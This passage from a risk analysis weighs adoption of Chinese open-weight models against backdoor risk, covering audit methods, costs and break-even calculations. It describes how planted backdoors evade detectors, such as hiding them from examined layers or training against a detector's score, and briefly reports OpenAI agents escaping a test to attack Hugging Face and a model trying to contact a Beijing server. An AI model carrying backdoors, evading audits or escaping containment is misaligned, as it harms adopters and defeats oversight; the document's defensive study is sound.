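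But the 41 models all had the same trigger and the same output, so the 88% applies to one backdoor planted many times. The team had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors itself. Success varied between model families, from 12 out of 12 for one of Microsoft's own models to four out of six for a small model based on Qwen. There were no false alarms in 13 models, but the true rate could still be about 20%. The final step also requires a measure of misbehaviour. The team used one for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and an auditor worried about something else would have to devise a third. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

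Published detection rates may also fall when outsiders check them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own backdoored models, and both performed worse than their inventors had claimed. One found only a third of the backdoors in the Microsoft models, even when the testers gave it the exact hidden behaviour.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a partial check of this kind on the scanner. It tested the scanner's starting assumption, that a backdoored model will write out its own trigger. The backdoor responded to a topic and a tone, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs the model produced without a prompt, only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test did not cover the full scanner, but the later steps have nothing to work on if the first yields no trigger. Microsoft's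 *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also warns that the scanner works best when a trigger produces one fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which another technique, simple probes of a model's internal activity, scored much higher, above 99%. This figure is the probability that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen case of triggered misbehaviour than to a randomly chosen normal case, not the probability that an audit finds a backdoor. The probe detects the misbehaviour as it begins, so the auditors would still have to supply the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect them to have suitable prompts. Such probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use.

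### Reading the trigger without running the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), published in November by an independent researcher, describes a way to find triggers without running the suspect model. The method starts with a model that the auditor trusts and a version of it that someone else has trained further. It subtracts one set of weights from the other to find what the further training changed. It then calculates how strongly those changes affect the way the model reads each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the effect should be unusually strong for a trigger word.

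This calculation is almost useless on its own, because any further training of a model tends to affect the same words. Khilar therefore trained several harmless versions of the trusted model and measured how far each word's score in the suspect model was from its usual range.

The planted backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong answer to a geography question whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger". For that phrase, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two families of small models. With so few tests, the true miss rate could still be nearly 20%.

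Khilar then found two ways to defeat the method. In one, the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines and made those layers look as though ordinary training had changed them. The method recovered the trigger in none of 16 such models. In the other, the attacker included the method's own score in the training, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the trigger's score low. The method had recovered the trigger in two out of two models before this change and recovered it in zero out of two afterward, while the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each of these models, so a longer list of suspects might have included it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms a longer list would produce.

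A test's detection rate can drop from near 100% to zero if the attacker has read about the test. An intelligence service that planned to sabotage a widely used model would presumably read the published research. Someone who uploads a tampered copy to a sharing site might not, so a clean result is better evidence against tampering by careless attackers than by skilled ones.

Like any comparison with an earlier version, the method can check only what a later company changed, so it would not help the payments company with a model that came directly from the original developer. Model size is another obstacle, since Khilar tested nothing above half a billion parameters. The paper also cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing scores 0.5).

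### When a second audit helps

An adopter who is unhappy with 50% detection power might commission a second audit with the same power. If the two audits' misses are independent, a quarter of backdoors escape both, so together the audits have 75% power, and two clean results reduce a prior of 1% to about 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same backdoors, the second audit adds nothing.

Tests often miss the same backdoors because some are harder to find than others. Khilar tested one family of models with several forms of disguise, and the method failed on the same two models nearly every time. Khilar advises treating these tests as one result instead of several confirmations.

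Repeated tests can be misleading if they are treated as independent. Suppose a scanner finds 90% of backdoors that respond to a fixed phrase and none that respond to a topic, and that a saboteur is equally likely to use either. The scan then has a power of 45%, and a clean result lowers a prior of 1% to about 0.55%. A second clean scan with the same tool lowers this only to 0.51%, even if chance alone decides which phrases the tool misses. Treating the two scans as independent would give 0.30%. Further scans could not bring the estimate below 0.5%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from topic triggers, which the scanner cannot detect.

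A second audit is therefore most useful when it looks for something the first did not. The payments company would learn more by combining a trigger scan with a study of how the model's code changes between customers than by hiring two firms that run the same scanner. Even then, a saboteur might design a backdoor that passes both tests.

### Limits in principle

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. Their result for auditors who can only query the model assumes secure digital signatures. Their results for auditors who can read every weight cover two simple kinds of network, and assume the hardness of "Continuous Learning With Errors" for one and "sparse PCA" for the other. Khilar notes that later work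 has extended such proofs to some larger networks, including image-recognition models.

These proofs apply to an attacker who constructs the weights deliberately. Most backdoors in experiments come from poisoned training examples, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this method cannot produce the same secrecy. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from examples, a defender can too. The argument covers backdoors that enter training only through the labels, or target answers, of the poisoned data. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, but an adopter auditing a downloaded model usually has no such examples. The result therefore shows that these backdoors can be detected in principle, but it doesn't give the payments company a practical way to find one.

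Experiments in less artificial conditions have been discouraging. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a backdoor's trigger when they already knew the harmful behaviour, which makes the search much easier. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as a prompt indicating that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

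### What an audit report should state

A decision-maker can put a clean audit into the formula only if the auditors state what they would have found if it were there. They need to list the types of backdoor the audit covered. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, divides them into those with a single fixed trigger, those that need several triggers together, and those that respond to meaning, sentence structure or style rather than to fixed wording. The auditors should also name the harmful behaviour they looked for, since a test for insecure code will not detect political manipulation.

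The report should then give the probability that the audit would detect each type of backdoor if it were present, measured if possible on the model under audit. To measure this, a separate team can plant backdoors in some copies of the model and have the auditors search all the copies without knowing which ones contain a backdoor. This would be expensive for the largest models, so auditors may have to use smaller models from the same family, and they should say so if they do.

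Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, follow two reporting practices that would suit any audit. They set their detector to aim for false alarms on no more than 5% of clean inputs, so that it could not achieve a high detection rate by flagging everything. They also report results separately for attackers who know the method and those who do not. The detector did well against attackers who did not know the method, but even an improved version missed attacks from those who did.

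For the payments company, the main entries might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model tested | The exact weight files, identified by hash, with the company's own settings |
| Access | Full weights and internal activity; no training data and no trusted earlier version |
| Types covered | Fixed phrases and topics that cause insecure code |
| Detection power | 17 of 20 planted phrase backdoors; 3 of 20 planted topic backdoors |
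| False alarms | 1 in 20 copies with harmless extra training |
| Attackers' knowledge | The team that planted the backdoors did not try to evade the tests |
| Not tried | Dates, writing styles, combinations of triggers, long conversations, use of tools |

The manager still has to judge which type a saboteur would use. If she thinks phrases and topics are equally likely, the audit's power is 50% and a prior risk of 1% falls to about 0.5%. If she thinks a competent saboteur would use a topic nine times out of ten, the power is only 22% and the risk remains near 0.8%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the saboteur would use something on the "not tried" list, and a 25% chance each for phrases and topics, the power is 25% and the risk is about 0.75%. How much these differences matter depends on what the company intends to let the model do.

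## What do adopters gain from these models, and what would refusing cost them?

A risk of half a percent may be worth taking for a large gain but not for a small one. The manager at the payments company therefore has to estimate what she would lose by turning down the Chinese model. She would use something else, so her loss is how much better the Chinese model is than the best alternative she would accept.

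Much of the public evidence on why companies choose these models comes from the House committees' report of 20 November 2026, "Beijing's AI Playbook". Its three case studies rest on what Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees in documents and briefings. The companies were defending their choice to sceptical questioners, so they had reason to overstate its benefits. But the committees, who want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, also concluded that companies were adopting them for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance.

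### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, running on a US-based provider's machines. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that each day an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and a model fine-tuned for the task summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Summarising a call is fairly easy for a modern model, and at some 90 million summaries a year, small differences in price add up. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Qwen "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the House committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility".

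DoorDash said its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had made "non-trivial" deployments of 25 families of Chinese models. It defined "non-trivial" as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, so all 25 together may have cost as little as $125,000. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace.

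One of DoorDash's uses closely resembles the one the payments company is considering. IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* describes an internal code review system that sends harder tasks to an American frontier model and lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said this arrangement outperformed its earlier one and cost less, but that is the company's own assessment, and the American model may account for much of the better performance.

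Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash, by contrast, told the committees that in addition to the file checks described earlier, it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails. File checks cannot catch a backdoor, so protection against one depends largely on how well DoorDash examines the model's outputs before anyone acts on them.

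Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its Cursor coding tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it didn't have to pay to train a large model from scratch. Jones reports that when Anysphere released Composer 2 in March 2026, it claimed performance comparable to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. The public learned of Kimi's role only after an independent developer identified it.

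Anysphere told the committees that it plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint. It has an unusually convenient alternative because SpaceX, which bought the company in August, develops the Grok models, and Cursor has helped to train them.

### How much cheaper are they?

Developers charge for online access to a model by the token, a piece of text, often a word or part of one. The committees say American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones, but Uren points out that the committees did not work out the cost of self-hosting.

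CAISI made a more careful comparison in April 2026, when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose as the most cost-competitive American model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Sai Molige of the security firm Forescout gives a higher estimate of the savings, saying that such models cost 60% to 90% less to run.

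A lower price per token also doesn't always mean a lower bill, because models differ in how many tokens they generate to reach an answer. A model that costs a third as much per token saves nothing if it generates three times as many.

Self-hosting replaces the price per token with the cost of machines, which the adopter pays even when they are idle. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so the weights alone would need ten chips.

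Suppose that the payments company's programmers use 15 billion tokens a year and that an American service charges $5 per million. (These prices are invented.) The American service would cost $75,000 a year, and a Chinese model at a thirtieth of the price would cost $2,500. Hosting a model on ten chips, rented around the clock at $3 an hour each, would cost about $263,000, so the programmers would have to use three and a half times as many tokens before self-hosting matched the American service. A small model that fits on one chip would cost about $26,000. For this company, self-hosting saves money only if a small model is good enough.

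An American cloud company that hosts a Chinese model can spread the cost of the chips among many customers and charge by the token. If the payments company used such a host, its prompts would stay out of China, but it would have to trust the host with them and trust it to run the same files its auditors examined.

### Control over the model

Some adopters would want the weights even if using them saved no money. A company can train an open-weight model further on its own records, keep those records on its own machines, and move the result to another host. In an open letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) argues that this protects customers from lock-in to a single provider. The argument is sound, though Microsoft has an interest in it because it rents out the computers on which many customers would run such models.

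A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner replaces it, whereas the provider of a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. This stability is especially useful to a company that has paid for an audit, because the findings still apply to the model it is using.

Hugging Face had a different reason for using a Chinese open-weight model in the summer of 2026, while trying to contain an attack by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. ITPro reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, later explained that the restrictions that stop people from misusing frontier models in attacks can also stop defenders from using them to investigate an attack. An organisation without a tested open-weight model in reserve is at a disadvantage in that situation. A payments company is an obvious target for attackers, so it would benefit from having one. An American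 open-weight model would provide the same benefit if it were capable enough.

Adopters who gain this control also take on work that a closed provider would otherwise do. Oliver Simonnet of the security company CultureAI told ITPro that organisations that host a model must secure and maintain it themselves. Assaf Morag of Flare, another security company, said that closed models generally come with stronger support and more predictable service.

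### What the usage figures show

Widespread use is some evidence that the benefits are real. OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models, reported that in August 2026 open-weight models accounted for 60% of the tokens requested from the United States. Most of those models were Chinese, so the Chinese share could have been anywhere from just over 30% to almost 60%.

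The committees warn that such data may "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter does not record what companies run on their own machines. But it also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its customers want to switch easily between models and probably care more than most about price. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because a company may give one a large, unimportant job that it would never pay an expensive model to do.

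Download counts are even harder to interpret, because a student who tries a model for an evening adds as much to the count as Airbnb does. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over a year, according to Bot Mutiny. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, more than those of Meta's and Google's models combined. Developers cannot supply a better figure, because people can use the weights without a contract. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

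These figures are good evidence that Chinese models are useful to American companies, but they don't measure how much any of those companies would lose by switching.

### The next-best model

An adopter willing to use a closed American model can get one that is more capable than the Chinese models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with 65 points in late November 2026. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and Tom's Hardware places models from OpenAI, Google and Meta between the two. This adopter would pay more and give up control of the weights by refusing the Chinese model, but would lose no capability.

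Researchers often express the difference as a delay. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts that model about eight months behind the American frontier, so in April 2026 it performed roughly as well as the best American models of August 2025. It did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Mozilla's estimate for September was three to six months. According to Tom's Hardware, the gap may now grow to nine months because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and American developers have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

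An eight-month delay matters more for some tasks than for others. The models of August 2025 could already summarise a support call, so Airbnb would gain little from using the newest American model for that. A company looking for subtle flaws in a payment system might gain a lot.

An adopter that needs the weights has fewer substitutes. The highest-ranked American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed. Uren lists Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab among the American companies that publish weights, and says their models are "just not as good". The French company Mistral also publishes weights, but Tom's Hardware mentions no European model in its account of the November standings.

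The gap has nearly closed among smaller models. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini in late November, and it scored 20 on the same index, level with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B. The 30-fold price difference does not apply here either. If both models are free to download and need similar hardware, they cost about the same to run. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) expresses concern that American organisations must choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. This is a fair description of the largest models, but a company that can manage with a small one now has Inkling 2 Mini as a third option.

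Two models with equal scores on a general index may perform differently on a particular job. The manager could test both models on 200 past code changes whose flaws her programmers have since found. If Qwen caught the flaw in 150 of them and Inkling in 144, she would miss at most three more flaws in every hundred by refusing Qwen, and a difference that small could be due to chance. She might then decide that the American model is good enough and stop worrying about backdoors in the Chinese one, although she would still need to check the American model for tampering and poisoned training data.

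### Costs that come later

Some drawbacks of adopting a Chinese model, such as losing access to updates, appear only after a company has come to rely on it. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its flagship, Qwen 4. A company that has built on Qwen, as Airbnb has, can keep the files it already holds, but it would have to send its data to Alibaba to use the new model. China's proposed export controls could push other developers to withhold their weights too. An old model keeps working, but it becomes less useful for writing code as programming libraries change and researchers discover new kinds of vulnerability.

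Licence terms can change too. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A version the company has already downloaded usually keeps its original licence, so the new requirement matters when the company wants to upgrade.

The legal position is less predictable. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to listed organisations. A listing does not itself forbid anyone from running a model the developer has already published, but it is a warning that further restrictions may follow. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government seemed certain to add more Chinese technology companies to the list. The committees now want to keep Chinese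 models out of federal contract work, so a government supplier might have to remove one at short notice. Even without a new rule, the three companies have had to spend time answering congressional investigators.

Any of these changes could force an adopter to replace its model. Replacement takes longest where the adopter has trained the model further or built other software around its behavior. Engineers can reuse the training examples, but they have to train the new model on them, rewrite prompts tailored to the old one, and retest the whole system.

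The manager can include the risk of a hurried replacement in her estimate. Suppose the Chinese model would save her company $50,000 a year for two years, and replacing it in a hurry would take $200,000 of engineers' time. If she puts the chance of that at 30%, the expected cost is $60,000, against savings of $100,000. At 50%, the expected cost equals the savings, before she counts any risk of sabotage. She might also have to replace a closed model in a hurry if its provider withdrew it, so she should subtract the expected cost of that from the Chinese model's.

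She can reduce the cost of switching models by keeping her prompts, tests and training examples in a form that works with other models, and by occasionally trying a second model on them. If that brought the cost down to $20,000, even a 50% chance of having to switch would reduce the expected savings by only $10,000.

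## For which uses is the remaining risk small enough?

A clean audit may leave the payments company's manager with a 0.5% chance that her model contains a backdoor. Whether she can accept that risk depends on what she uses the model for, because a backdoor that would spoil a summary in one job could expose customers' money in another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a change of setting can alter a model's risk considerably even if its capabilities stay the same. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, develops open-weight models and so has an interest in how people judge them. The framework's list of risks covers misuse and accidents rather than sabotage by a developer, but the point about setting applies to sabotage at least as well.

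### The break-even rule

Let B be the yearly benefit of the model over the next-best one, C the yearly cost of safeguards, and L the loss if sabotage succeeds. If p is the added yearly probability of successful sabotage, the company should expect to lose pL a year on average. The model is worth using when B − C is larger than that, which means:

p < (B − C) / L

Suppose that B is $500,000 and C is $100,000, so that $400,000 a year remains. If successful sabotage would cost $2 million, using the model pays as long as the yearly probability is below 20%. If it would cost $400 million, the limit is 0.1%. (These amounts are only illustrations, as are the company's other figures below.)

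Safeguards raise the cost, C, but lower the probability of a loss, p. An extra $50,000 of code review that cut the annual probability from 0.2% to 0.1% would reduce expected losses by $400,000 a year if the loss, L, were $400 million, but by only $2,000 a year if L were $2 million.

The word "added" matters because the alternative has risks too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses the term "marginal risk" for the extent to which open models increase misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The same reasoning applies to sabotage. If the yearly chance of successful sabotage is 0.15% with the Chinese model and 0.06% with the American one that the manager would otherwise use, the added risk is 0.09%. This is below the 0.1% limit, although the Chinese model's total risk is above it.

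The suspect model can even write more secure code than the alternative. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, wrote more secure code on average than other models of the same size. A company that replaced an American non-reasoning model with a Chinese reasoning model might therefore end up with fewer security flaws overall, even if the new model wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned a few particular subjects.

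### From a backdoor to a loss

The manager's 0.5% is the chance that a backdoor exists, whereas p is the yearly chance that one does damage. Security analysts often split a probability like this into steps. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains how guidance from NIST does so for an attack that floods a website with traffic. The analyst estimates how likely the attack is, then how likely an attack is to take the site down, and combines the two. For a backdoor there are four steps:

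1. The model contains a backdoor.
2. The trigger occurs in this use during the year.
3. A person or program acts on the sabotaged output.
4. No check catches the sabotage before it does harm.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives p, provided that the manager estimates each one assuming the earlier steps have happened. For example, a random phrase might be unlikely to appear in a payments company's work, but someone who planted a backdoor would probably choose a trigger that does appear in the work of valuable targets.

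She should also allow for triggers that occur repeatedly. If a check catches 95% of sabotaged outputs, the chance that at least one of 14 gets through is about 51%. Reviewers would probably take the first one they caught for an ordinary mistake, fix it and carry on. If they recognised it as sabotage, they would stop using the model and avoid the rest.

### Four uses compared

The first use is summarising public documents, such as regulators' announcements. The model is given nothing secret, and a reader can check the summary against the original. Political slant is a more likely problem here than sabotage. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. An adopter who knows this can use another model for such subjects.

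Customer support is riskier because anyone can write to a support desk, so an attacker who knew the trigger could type it. The damage depends on what the assistant can do. An attacker gains little if it only drafts replies for staff to send, but if it can issue refunds or change the email address on an account, he could steal money until somebody noticed. The company has to guard against such theft anyway, since outsiders can also hijack an assistant that has no backdoor.

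When a model writes code for a company's live systems, the trigger might be a company name in the existing files, which would then appear in almost every request. Programmers also have little reason to reject sabotaged code that works. When CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 for a Uyghur community website, every version had severe security flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. Such a flaw stays in the live system even after the company deletes the model. In ITPro, Sai Molige of Forescout advises companies to scan code before it goes live, whichever model wrote it. These scans help with the fourth step, although a saboteur can choose a flaw that common scanners miss.

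The most dangerous of the four uses is operating industrial or government systems, where a model might send commands to pumps, power lines or an agency's network. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state hacking group, has already prepared to disrupt American infrastructure, so a saboteur would probably choose a trigger that occurs in these systems. Commands may also take effect before anyone can review them. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two House committee chairmen recommended in November that Chinese models be removed from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. In July the same chairmen had acknowledged the models' practical benefits and asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar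 Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

The table puts illustrative numbers on these differences. It assumes that $400,000 a year remains after safeguards in every case.

| Use | Trigger occurs in a year | Someone acts on the output | Checks miss it | Loss | The use pays if the chance of a backdoor is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising public documents | 5% | 10% | 50% | $2 million | Any level, even 100% |
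| Customer support | 20% | 50% | 50% | $20 million | 40% |
| Writing production code | 20% | 80% | 25% | $400 million | 2.5% |
| Operating industrial or government systems | 50% | 100% | 50% | $4 billion | 0.04% |

For production code, multiplying 20%, 80% and 25% gives a 4% chance that an existing backdoor does damage within a year. With a possible loss of $400 million, the $400,000 benefit exceeds the expected loss only if the yearly chance of damage is below 0.1%, so the chance that a backdoor exists must be below 2.5% (0.1% divided by 4%). At the manager's estimate of 0.5%, the yearly chance of damage is 0.02% and the expected loss is $80,000, well below the benefit. For industrial systems, the expected loss would be $5 million.

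People who disagree about how likely sabotage is can still agree about some of these uses. After an audit with 50% detection power, the sceptic described earlier puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 20,000, and the worried analyst puts it at 1 in 39. Both would accept the model for the summaries and the support assistant. The analyst would narrowly reject it for production code, because a 2.6% chance of a backdoor is just above the 2.5% limit for that use. The analyst would also firmly reject it for the industrial system, where the sceptic would allow it. An audit would need a detection power above 99% to change the analyst's mind about the industrial system.

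### What "low stakes" means, and how the label fails

An adopter can test whether a use is low-stakes by asking whether it would still be worth having if the model contained a backdoor. High-stakes uses require a lower probability of a backdoor than any current audit can support. The audit's quality matters most for the uses in between, such as production code.

An adopter can often judge whether a use's risk is small enough without calculating it. She can first consider whether the company could undo the harm. It can correct a bad summary, but it cannot make leaked customer records private again. She can then consider how sensitive the data the model sees is and how many people an error would affect, since a faulty email affects one customer and a faulty code library affects every product built on it. The last consideration is whether a person or program checks the output before it takes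 effect, and whether that check could detect the harm in question. For example, a test that only confirms that code runs would not detect a missing password check.

Molige told ITPro that the cost case is strong for "general-purpose, non-sensitive work at scale" if the adopter hosts and audits the model. Such work is a reasonable starting point, but even work on harmless data can have serious consequences. For example, the payments company might use the model to summarise public warnings about software vulnerabilities, and its engineers might use the summaries to decide which systems to repair first. A summary that leaves out one warning could then leave a payment server open to attack. Nobody would notice the omission without reading the original warnings, which the summaries were meant to make unnecessary.

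The use can also change after the manager has approved it. A programmer might ask the model for a quick prototype of a tool that forecasts how much cash the company needs each day. If the prototype works well, the finance team may be relying on it six months later, although nobody approved the model for production code. Just Security warns that code written for a start-up may also end up with a defence contractor. The manager therefore has to repeat the calculation whenever a tool gets new users, data or permissions.

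Small errors that don't look serious individually can add up to a large loss. If an assistant as busy as Airbnb's, with 80,000 exchanges a day, had a backdoor that overpaid customers by $2 in 1% of exchanges, it would cost $584,000 a year, more than the $400,000 benefit in the example. The coding flaws that CrowdStrike found also show up only in the average across many outputs. For this kind of harm, L should be the total loss before someone is likely to notice, and a reviewer who looks at one output at a time may never notice.

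### When expected loss is a poor guide

The break-even rule requires a probability, but nobody has a reliable one for sabotage. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) cautions that risk assessments are often not "precise instruments of measurement". Cass Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) discusses a harder case, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

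Sunstein points out that break-even analysis can still work if the uncertainty has bounds. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it, even if they don't know where in that range the benefits fall. Similarly, the manager can approve the summaries without estimating the chance of sabotage, because they are worth using at any probability. But if she knows only that the chance of a backdoor is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 20, she cannot use the rule to decide about production code, because the 2.5% limit falls inside that range.

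One traditional approach is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the probabilities do depend on how the manager divides up the possibilities. If she lists "backdoor" and "no backdoor", each gets 50%. If she instead lists "phrase trigger", "topic trigger", "date trigger" and "no backdoor", the chance of a backdoor rises to 75%, though she has learned nothing.

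She could also wait for better evidence. A six-month delay would cost her company $200,000 in lost benefits, so waiting makes sense only if she has reason to expect something useful in that time, such as a scanner that works on large models.

Expected loss can understate a risk when the loss would be ruinous. An insurer with thousands of unrelated risks can treat a 0.02% annual chance of losing $400 million as an $80,000 yearly cost, because its gains and losses average out. A payments company with $100 million of capital would go bankrupt the first time, so it may reasonably pay much more than $80,000 a year to avoid the risk. Expected loss also leaves out other people's losses unless the manager includes them, and a backdoor in a popular model could hurt many adopters and their customers at once.

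Some philosophers and regulators therefore prefer rules that focus on the worst case. Under the maximin rule, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein cites an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which one option leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the other to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that being shot was extremely unlikely might take the first option, but most people who had no idea of the odds would take the second.

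John Rawls thought that maximin was sensible only when the person choosing cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the amount she is sure of, and faces an outcome she could hardly accept. Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. A power company deciding whether to let a Chinese model control its grid nearly meets all these conditions. It cannot estimate the chance of sabotage well, $400,000 means little to it, and a long blackout could kill people. The threat is also realistic enough, given Volt Typhoon's record and experiments in which researchers planted backdoors, although nobody has documented one in a major Chinese model. The payments company's support assistant does not meet the conditions, because the company could survive a $20 million loss.

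The standard objection to precautionary rules is that the alternatives carry risks too. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strongest version of the principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids inaction as well as action. A closed American model might also sabotage a system, and a company that used no model would rely on programmers, who get tired and miss flaws. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after a closed American one had refused to analyse the break-in. A strict rule against Chinese models would have removed that option during the attack. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* concludes from this that the risks do not divide neatly between American and Chinese models.

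The objection works well against a general ban but less well against Gardiner's narrower principle. Even under that principle, maximin alone gives the power company no reason to choose an American model over a Chinese one, because the worst outcome of letting either control the grid without supervision is the same blackout. Taken strictly, the rule is an argument against giving any model that much control. To prefer the American model, the power company has to judge that sabotage is less likely with it, and maximin ignores probability. But the company only needs to rank the two risks, and a ranking is much easier to defend than a number. The Chinese state has a motive to disrupt American infrastructure that an American developer lacks.

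The payments company could use the same kind of ranking for losses it could not survive, and the break-even rule for the others. It would then use the Chinese model for summaries and support, where it could absorb the loss, and probably choose an American model for the code that moves customers' money. Under the earlier assumptions, choosing the American model for that code would cost an extra $400,000 a year and avoid a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of bankruptcy. The manager should first consider whether spending that $400,000 on something else, such as extra code review, would prevent more ruinous flaws than refusing the Chinese model. If extra review would, the cautious choice is to use the Chinese model and spend the savings on review.

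## How much protection do limits on tools, network access and outputs give?

Limits on what a model can do affect the later terms of the manager's calculation: whether sabotaged output leads to an action, whether a check catches it, and how much harm a successful attack would do. They don't change the chance that the model contains a backdoor. Their advantage over an audit is that nobody has to guess the trigger. A server that cannot reach the internet cannot send data there, whatever word or date activates the backdoor.

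Most of these limits are older than language models. The fullest official advice on applying them to AI is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It covers agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a goal with little supervision. The agencies advise organisations to apply their existing security principles to AI, as they would to any other IT system.

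### Closing off the files and the network

Safe file formats keep out malicious code and verified hashes reveal later tampering, but neither protects against behaviour that the developer trained into the model. The hash check works only if the payments company gets the publisher's hash from somewhere other than the site that supplied the file, because an attacker who controlled that site could replace both. The company should also check the hash every time it loads the weights, in case an intruder has replaced the file since the last check.

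Blocking outbound connections stops the most direct way of sending out stolen data. A firewall on a separate machine, which the model cannot reconfigure, refuses every connection the model's server tries to open. A rule like this blocked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's attempt to reach a server in Beijing, and it would have worked equally well whether sabotage or sloppy training data caused the attempt.

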